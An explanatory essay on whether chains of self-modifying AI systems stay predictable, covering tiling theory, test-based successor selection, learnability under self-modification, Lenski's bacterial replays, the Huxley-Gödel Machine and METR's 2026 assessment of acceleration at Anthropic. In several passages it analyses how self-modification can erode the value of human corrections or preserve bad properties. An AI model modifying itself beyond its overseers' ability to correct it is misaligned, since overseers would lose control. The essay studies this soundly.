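Demski and colleagues divide an agent into "agent-moments", one for each decision, and define trust between them. One agent-moment trusts another, with respect to a particular set of possible modifications, if it would not prefer to make any of them given the chance. A set of properties tiles if earlier moments trust later ones to keep those properties. A desirable property will rarely tile by itself. For example, if the argument that version 1 won't delete files depends on how it makes decisions, later versions have to keep that way of making decisions too.

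Some ways of making decisions give an agent a reason to replace them. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment, a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the flip, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Before the flip, such an agent would want to rewrite itself as one that pays. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this problem by choosing what the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand.

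One form of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses responses to all possible observations in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that only the agent's outward behaviour affects its results. Any self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying anything, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent has already worked out everything its later self will do. A powerful agent would have to do some new thinking in each situation.

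An agent using UDT 1.0 considers one observation at a time and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased. It receives $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, choosing red has the higher expected payoff, although choosing green both times would pay more.

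Demski and colleagues assume there are no such traps and prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one. The agent has to know what decision rule its later self will use, but not which actions that rule will produce. Vinge's principle requires this kind of reasoning.

The theorem covers only modifications that change the agent's response to a single observation and don't trigger another modification, so version 2a's new planning code would be far outside its scope. The agent must also judge the value of its later choice accurately, or overestimate it, before knowing what that choice will be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they concede that it almost violates the Vingean principle. They present all their results as mathematical sketches.

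*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption about value by allowing the agent to misjudge it by at most ε. If the other assumptions hold, a self-modifying action can then seem better than the best ordinary action by at most the same ε. If the agent learns and some further conditions hold, the average error over time tends to zero.

An agent's error rate can fall towards zero even if it never stops making mistakes, for example if it makes one at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. If one of those mistakes removes its ability to correct itself, the low error rate does not help. Demski and colleagues see a related difficulty with permanent changes in general, because a learning agent will never have observed all of their consequences.

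### Tests instead of proofs

The DGM and the AI laboratories don't run into Löb's theorem, because they judge successors by tests rather than proofs. Engineers accept new versions of ordinary software the same way. The tiling results may therefore seem irrelevant to current AI.

This objection is right about how present systems work, but tests of version 1 provide limited evidence about the versions it will produce. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves this with two artificial systems that have the same language model, first agent, tests, selection rule and first successor. The first agent's outputs on four tasks are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the successor's are 1, 0, 0 and 1. In both systems, the successor then proposes the same change to its code. The change turns the second output into a 1 in one system but has no effect in the other, where no later modification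 brings any improvement either. The first step's measurements are identical in both systems, so no amount of testing at that step could tell them apart. The proof allows code changes to have arbitrary effects, so designers might avoid the problem by restricting those effects.

A long chain also requires very reliable tests. To keep the total risk of a disastrous modification below 1% over 1,000 modifications, the average risk per modification must be no more than about one in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 independent trials of each modification without a failure. A proof could replace these trials, but only if its axioms described the system and its surroundings correctly.

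Lu sets out what else is needed for a higher test score to be good evidence of improvement in actual use. The designers must limit the chance of accepting a bad successor over the whole run, even though each candidate depends on earlier results. If 100 useless candidates each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five will pass. To keep the chance of accepting any of them below 5%, the designers would have to reduce each one's chance to about 0.05%. Lu's method also compares the old and new versions on fresh tasks and makes a separately justified allowance for differences between the tests and actual use.

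Repeating a check can make it more reliable. If a checker gives the right verdict at least two-thirds of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of N checks is wrong with probability at most e^(−N/18). For 101 checks, this is under 0.4%. But asking the same language model 101 times may not give independent verdicts, because it could make the same mistake every time.

### Edits that make learning unreliable

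Statistical guarantees may also stop applying as the learner changes. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies one such guarantee, distribution-free PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnability. With enough examples from any distribution, a learner with this guarantee will probably choose a prediction rule almost as good as the best one available to it. The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the available rules are.

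They measure this flexibility, or capacity, by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of examples that the rules can label in every combination of yes and no. Suppose each rule labels all numbers above some cut-off as yes and the rest as no. These rules can label a single number either way, but given two numbers, such as 3 and 5, they can't label the smaller one yes and the larger one no, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules that label numbers yes only inside an adjustable interval have a VC dimension of 2.

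In the paper's model, an agent modifies itself whenever it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, u. Under the paper's assumptions, learnability survives self-modification if and only if

sup VC(H′) < ∞, taken over all H′ in H_reach(u)

H_reach(u) is the collection of all sets of prediction rules that the learner could reach through changes favoured by u, and H′ is any one of those sets. The supremum, sup, is the smallest number that none of their VC dimensions exceeds, or infinity if there is no such number. It isn't enough for each version to have a finite VC dimension, because if the dimensions of successive versions are 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, no single number of examples is enough for all of them.

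A utility function can lead an agent past this boundary if it never penalises a better fit to the existing data and gives a small bonus for extra capacity. The agent may then keep accepting changes that add capacity and let it fit its 1,000 examples perfectly, until it could fit any labels for those examples, including random ones. A perfect fit would then no longer be evidence that the agent could predict the next example. The proof uses the bonus, but Wang and colleagues point out that an agent can cross the boundary without one if nothing limits the growth of its capacity.

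The paper's remedy is a rule with two gates. One sets a maximum capacity before the agent sees the validation data, a separate set of examples for judging changes. The other requires a new version's measured error to be lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ, where ε allows for error in each measurement and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. If ε is 2 percentage points and τ is 1, a version with a measured error of 20% can be replaced only by one with 15% or less. With high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ, so a version with a true error of 20% can have at most 20 accepted successors after it. In the paper's numerical experiments, an agent with both gates accepted a few early changes and then stopped, while agents without them kept changing and got worse at predicting new data.

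The guarantee covers the worst case, so a system that loses it may still learn well from the data it actually receives. Large neural networks often predict well even when standard VC bounds don't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes independent examples from a fixed distribution, but an AI's actions may change the data it later receives. The agent in the model considers only its immediate utility, and one that valued its future ability to learn might reject a harmful change.

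*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human correction. If a system's capacity can grow without limit, a finite set of corrections may stop generalising to new situations. A thousand corrections might teach version 0 which files it may delete, but a much more flexible version 2a could follow all of them and still delete the wrong file in a new case.

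### What a successful guarantee would establish

If version 0 could prove that every later version would ask before deleting a file, people would know something important about the whole chain, but not what planning code version 2a would contain, what 2b would work on or when either would appear. The proof could also preserve a bad property as reliably as a good one. Demski and colleagues therefore hope to apply the same mathematics to people deciding whether to trust the first AI, which could help work out which properties are worth preserving.

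## What repeated runs and measured trends show about predictability

Without a proof about later versions, a forecaster has to rely on how similar chains of AI models have turned out before. Insurers can predict roughly how many houses in a large city will burn down next year because thousands of similar houses are close to repeated runs of one experiment. A laboratory's chain of AI models runs only once, so it doesn't provide such a sample.

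A single run shows very little about how likely a good outcome is. Suppose that version 0, if run many times, would lead to a good outcome in a fraction p of the runs. If p were 5%, a single run would still end well one time in twenty, so by the usual statistical standard one success rules out only values of p below 5%. Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would rule out every value below about 78%, because 0.78¹² is about 0.05.

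The many modifications within one chain don't make up for this, because each version starts from the one before it. A hundred successful modifications may all have depended on one lucky early choice. Branches such as 2a and 2b are not independent trials either. Rival laboratories also are not independent, because they share researchers and training methods.

Better evidence would come from starting many chains from the same version 0, keeping them apart and saving copies along the way. Training several generations of large AI models twelve times would be too expensive, but biologists have been doing something similar with bacteria since 1988.

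### Twelve populations from one ancestor

In February 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestral strain. Each population lives in its own flask, in a solution with a little glucose. Every day, researchers move 1% of the bacteria to a fresh flask, where they multiply a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100), before the glucose runs out. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample, which they can later revive and grow in the same flask as its descendants. Relative fitness is the descendants' growth rate divided by the ancestor's, so the ancestor has a fitness of 1.

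Each generation consists of slightly modified copies of the last, as in a chain of AI versions, but bacteria don't evaluate changes before making them. Their mutation process is not completely fixed, though, since six of the twelve populations had evolved much higher mutation rates by generation 50,000.

Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski (2013), in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*, compared two formulas for fitness w after t generations:

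Hyperbola: w = 1 + at/(t + b)

Power law: w = (bt + 1)^a

The constants a and b have different values in the two formulas. The hyperbola levels off at 1 + a, while the power law keeps rising forever, but more and more slowly. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.005, round values that roughly reproduce the measurements, the power law gives a fitness of 1.27 at generation 2,000, 1.48 at 10,000 and 1.74 at 50,000. The power law fitted the data better than the hyperbola. When Wiser and colleagues fitted both curves to only the first 20,000 generations, the power law's prediction for generation 50,000 was close to the measured fitness, while the hyperbola's was too low.

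All twelve populations followed similar curves, and the differences between them were small compared with the gain they shared. Someone who had watched two or three flasks for a few years could have forecast the others well.

The same person would have missed the most striking event in the experiment, when one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to use citrate as food. The solution in the flasks contains citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it when oxygen is present, and for more than 30,000 generations no population did. By generation 31,500, some bacteria in one population could, and that population later grew several times larger. One success in twelve is compatible with anything from a 0.2% to a 38% chance of citrate use evolving in that time (the 95% confidence interval), so even twelve runs are too few to estimate the odds of a rare innovation precisely.

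### Restarting from the frozen samples

Citrate use had two likely explanations. It might depend on an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in this one population might have made a more ordinary mutation enough. If the first explanation were right, bacteria revived from an early sample would be just as likely to evolve citrate use as bacteria from a late one.

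Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this in *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*. They revived samples of different ages from the population that had evolved citrate use and let them evolve again. In the first set of replays, 4 of 72 new populations evolved citrate use, all from late samples. The researchers then screened many more cells and found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. The researchers concluded that at least one preparatory mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

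At that point the population still could not use citrate, and only the replays, not its fitness curve, showed that it was closer to doing so than the other eleven. Most replays failed even with the preparation in place, so the best possible forecast at generation 30,000 would have given the population a low chance of evolving citrate use, though a far higher one than the ancestor's.

The odds also depend on the conditions. Citrate-using *E. coli* took 31,500 generations to appear in Lenski's flasks, but in 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich obtained them within about 100 generations by growing the bacteria where citrate was the main food available. An AI capability that hardly ever appears under one set of tests might similarly appear quickly under another.

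Replaying the process would be simple because researchers can store an exact copy of version 1 for almost nothing. They could restart from it twenty times with different random numbers and count how often planning code like 2a's appeared. A run of the Darwin Gödel Machine costs about $22,000, so twelve would cost around $264,000, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

### Judging a version by its descendants

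An agent can also have hidden potential, like the bacteria at generation 20,000. Systems that build trees of self-modifying agents usually favour parents with high test scores, assuming that agents that program well will have successors that do too. Wenyi Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025). They compared the measure two earlier systems used to choose parents, essentially the agent's own score, with how well the agent's descendants later performed.

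On tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the correlation between an agent's own score and its descendants' quality was 0.44 for the Self-Improving Coding Agent and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On Polyglot, the correlations were 0.27 and 0.38. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so an agent's own score accounted for roughly 7% to 19% of the variation in its descendants' quality.

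The paper calls an agent's potential to produce good descendants its metaproductivity. The biologist Julian Huxley used "clade" for an ancestor together with all its descendants, and the paper defines clade metaproductivity (CMP) as

CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)], over all agents a′ in the clade of a

where U is an agent's score and the expectation covers the ways the search might continue. In words, it is the score we should expect from the best member of the clade by the end of the search. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) notes a theorem in the paper that, under certain assumptions, anyone who knew the true CMP could simulate a Gödel machine. Knowing it exactly would mean knowing how the search would turn out, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it from results so far:

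estimated CMP(a) = tests passed by the whole clade / tests attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A has passed 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 10 of 50, while agent B has passed 4 of 10 and its descendants 30 of 50. A has the higher individual score, but A and its descendants, its clade, have together passed 16 of 60 tests (27%), while B's clade has passed 34 of 60 (57%). The program would usually choose B as the next parent. It chooses by a random draw that depends on both the pass rate and the number of tests, so an agent whose clade has few results can still be chosen.

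These estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with the descendants' quality on the SWE-bench tasks and 0.63 on Polyglot. The gain in final scores was small. The best agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task SWE-bench subset, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine under the same conditions. That is a difference of two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. On Polyglot the scores were 30.5% and 27.1%. The reduction in computing time was much larger, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517 on SWE-bench and from 2,385 to 347 on Polyglot. Better choices of parents do not account for all of this reduction, because the new system also spread its tests out and stopped testing agents that looked weak.

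This method can rate an ancestor only after it has descendants. A program that can produce hundreds of cheap agents and discard most of them has plenty of descendants to work with. A company that releases a few large models a year can learn about a model's descendants only by building them, so it has to forecast mainly from the trend in its models' scores.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside study of such a trend comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. They concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called the estimate very uncertain and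 said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Much of the public evidence comes from a single index, AECI, which is Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a different statement of the same result, that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the previous two years.

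METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train the models, did not cause the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration came from AI. Other causes probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, although there were signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own.

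Staff also estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because, according to Infobae, people had put little effort into answering, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a note that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the note, much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development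 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them because, he said, the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that some critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it depends on.

### How firm the doubling is

METR listed several ways its estimate could be wrong. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. The earlier rate may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. But automating more research tasks could speed up progress more than the estimate allows for.

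A rate calculated from a few data points also depends on which points are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise not changed. In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic estimated a factor of about 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when it added newer, unreleased models that nobody outside the company can test. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a report on a small news site, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when the data include models from all developers.

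dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, tried other trend lines on METR's graph. A single jump at Mythos does not fit the points by itself, but a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits quite well. METR's central estimate and this one agree that something sped up. They differ on how much of the past year's gain was a one-off, and a one-off gain will not necessarily happen again next year.

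Model capabilities are also "getting harder to measure", according to the full title of METR's November post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's better-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times longer or shorter. A consistent error cancels out when we compare one model with the next, so the pace of improvement can be easier to measure than the level. The analysis could not rule out an error that grows with task difficulty, which would not cancel out.

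Small errors matter most when a company has tied its policy to a particular number. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the old rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August, the company said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research significantly but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that document. METR's interval is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, even though only 2 would meet the threshold.

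### What forecasters had expected

Most forecasters had expected less acceleration. Thezvi writes that METR's team did not expect it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt, who also studies AI progress, had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from earlier in 2026, predicted that growth in METR's time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's index does not show such a slowdown, but it measures something different and so cannot refute the prediction.

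Forecasts of how much faster researchers will work can't be compared directly with forecasts of how much faster models will improve. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, started from Anthropic's statement that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated in July that coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good as the old. Others at METR disagreed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called it very unlikely that AI was as useful to the company as having all its staff work four times as fast. A gain that large would lead to a radical change of forecast, according to the title.

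Lifland and colleagues compared METR's estimate with *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that some of them had helped write. By their calculation, AI was now speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario. They had previously expected slower progress. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines in the group, had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. After METR's report, all the forecasters in the group thought AI would probably reach it in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development.

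One report about one company led experienced forecasters to shift their predictions by a year or more. Thezvi thinks they should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same thing. A forecast that changes this much because of a few new data points was not very well supported, and the new one may be no better.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence, gave the boldest reading of the result. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI is doubling the overall pace, it must be speeding up the researchers by much more.

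Cotra reasons that AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. Training compute is still growing at the old rate, so better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If each used to contribute half, doubling the total rate of progress requires the contribution from algorithms to rise from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total, a threefold increase. If algorithms used to contribute two-thirds, the factor is 2.5. Cotra allows for anything from 2 to 3.

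Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour L and experiment compute K matter equally, in which case

rate of algorithmic progress = √(L × K)

If K stays on its old path, L has to rise fourfold to double the rate and ninefold to triple it. Faster research also uses up the easiest ideas sooner, so maintaining the new pace takes even more labour. Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps 10 times, which she notes is close to the factor of 12 from Anthropic's staff polls. That agreement adds little support to her estimate if METR was right to regard those polls as very weak evidence.

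Better models speed up the researchers, who then produce still better models sooner. Cotra calculates that if this acceleration keeps compounding, AI will reach superintelligence within a year. She calls this a naive extrapolation, and it does assume that no new obstacles arise. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

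In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) says he at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later came to think that people were reading too much into them. One of his objections concerns K. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli thinks compute for experiments is a likely cause of the acceleration. That would greatly change Cotra's figures. If experiment compute were three times its old trend, labour would have to rise only threefold, not ninefold, to triple the rate, since √(3 × 3) = 3. A speed-up that depends on buying more chips for experiments also can't compound by itself, because somebody has to keep buying them.

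Tadepalli also objects that automating AI research is not the same as reaching superintelligence. Many people with longer timelines accept that AI may soon do AI research well, but expect progress in other fields to depend on data that can only come from the outside world. Anthropic's benchmark scores have no bearing on that disagreement. If the sceptics are right, the chain could go through many more versions and become extremely good at producing successors, yet still be ordinary at running a factory.

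Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. He uses OpenAI's data on the length of internal research tasks that its models complete with 80% success. From June to October, that length grew far more slowly than in the *AI 2027* scenario or in extrapolations of METR's time horizons. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released comparable figures. Anthropic's models may therefore have improved faster than OpenAI's on real work, or both companies' benchmark scores may be rising faster than their models' performance on real work.

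### Why early data cannot decide between them

In thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz remarks that when something is growing exponentially, small changes in acceleration can make dramatic differences to when things happen. A simple growth law makes this exact. It is purely illustrative, and nobody has fitted it to data on AI:

dA/dt = A^(1+e)

Here A is the system's capability and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. The number e describes the feedback. If e is zero, A always grows by the same percentage per unit of time, which is ordinary exponential growth. If e is 0.1, each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by about 7%, because a better system is slightly better at improving itself. If e is −0.1, each doubling lowers it by about 7%, because improvements get slightly harder to find. When e is not zero and A starts at 1, the solution is

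A = (1 − et)^(−1/e)

| Feedback | A at time 1 | A at time 2 | A at time 5 | A at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = −0.1 | 2.59 | 6.19 | 57.7 | 1,024 |
| e = 0 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 148 | About 22,000 |
| e = 0.1 | 2.87 | 9.31 | 1,024 | Unbounded |

At time 1, the highest value is only 11% above the lowest, and a measurement error of 5% either way would be enough to confuse neighbouring rows. At time 10, one system has grown about a thousandfold, another is more than twenty times as capable as that, and the third has no finite value. No real system becomes infinite, so the third system's growth law must stop applying before its value does, for example because chips or electricity run short. The law cannot be used to predict when that will happen.

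Lenski's bacteria follow the same kind of law. If w = (bt + 1)^a, then dw/dt is proportional to w^(1 − 1/a), so e is −1/a. With a at about 0.1, e is about −10, and a doubling of fitness would cut the percentage growth rate by a factor of about a thousand. Diminishing returns this strong keep all twelve populations close to the same curve, which is a large part of why 20,000 generations were enough to predict the next 30,000. A chain of AI versions with e close to zero lacks these strong diminishing returns. The sign of e matters most, but it is also the hardest thing to determine from early data.

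The law also helps explain how a doubled pace can lead to a forecast of superintelligence within a year. When e is positive, the percentage growth rate is 1/(1 − et) times its starting value. It has doubled when et reaches one half, and capability becomes infinite when et reaches 1, so the doubling always comes halfway to that point. Suppose the feedback began in October 2025 and had doubled Anthropic's pace by October 2026. Capability would then become infinite in October 2027, where the law breaks down. That is much the same date as Cotra's, though the calculation is not Cotra's. If the pace had instead tripled, the date would be April 2027, and if it had risen by a factor of 1.3, early 2030. All three factors are within the range that METR said would not surprise it.

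The calculation also assumes that the pace rose smoothly through the year because the models were improving. If the pace instead doubled once in late 2025 and then stayed there, e is zero and there is no such date. The index would still have gained about as much over the year as was observed, and capability would keep growing exponentially at the new rate.
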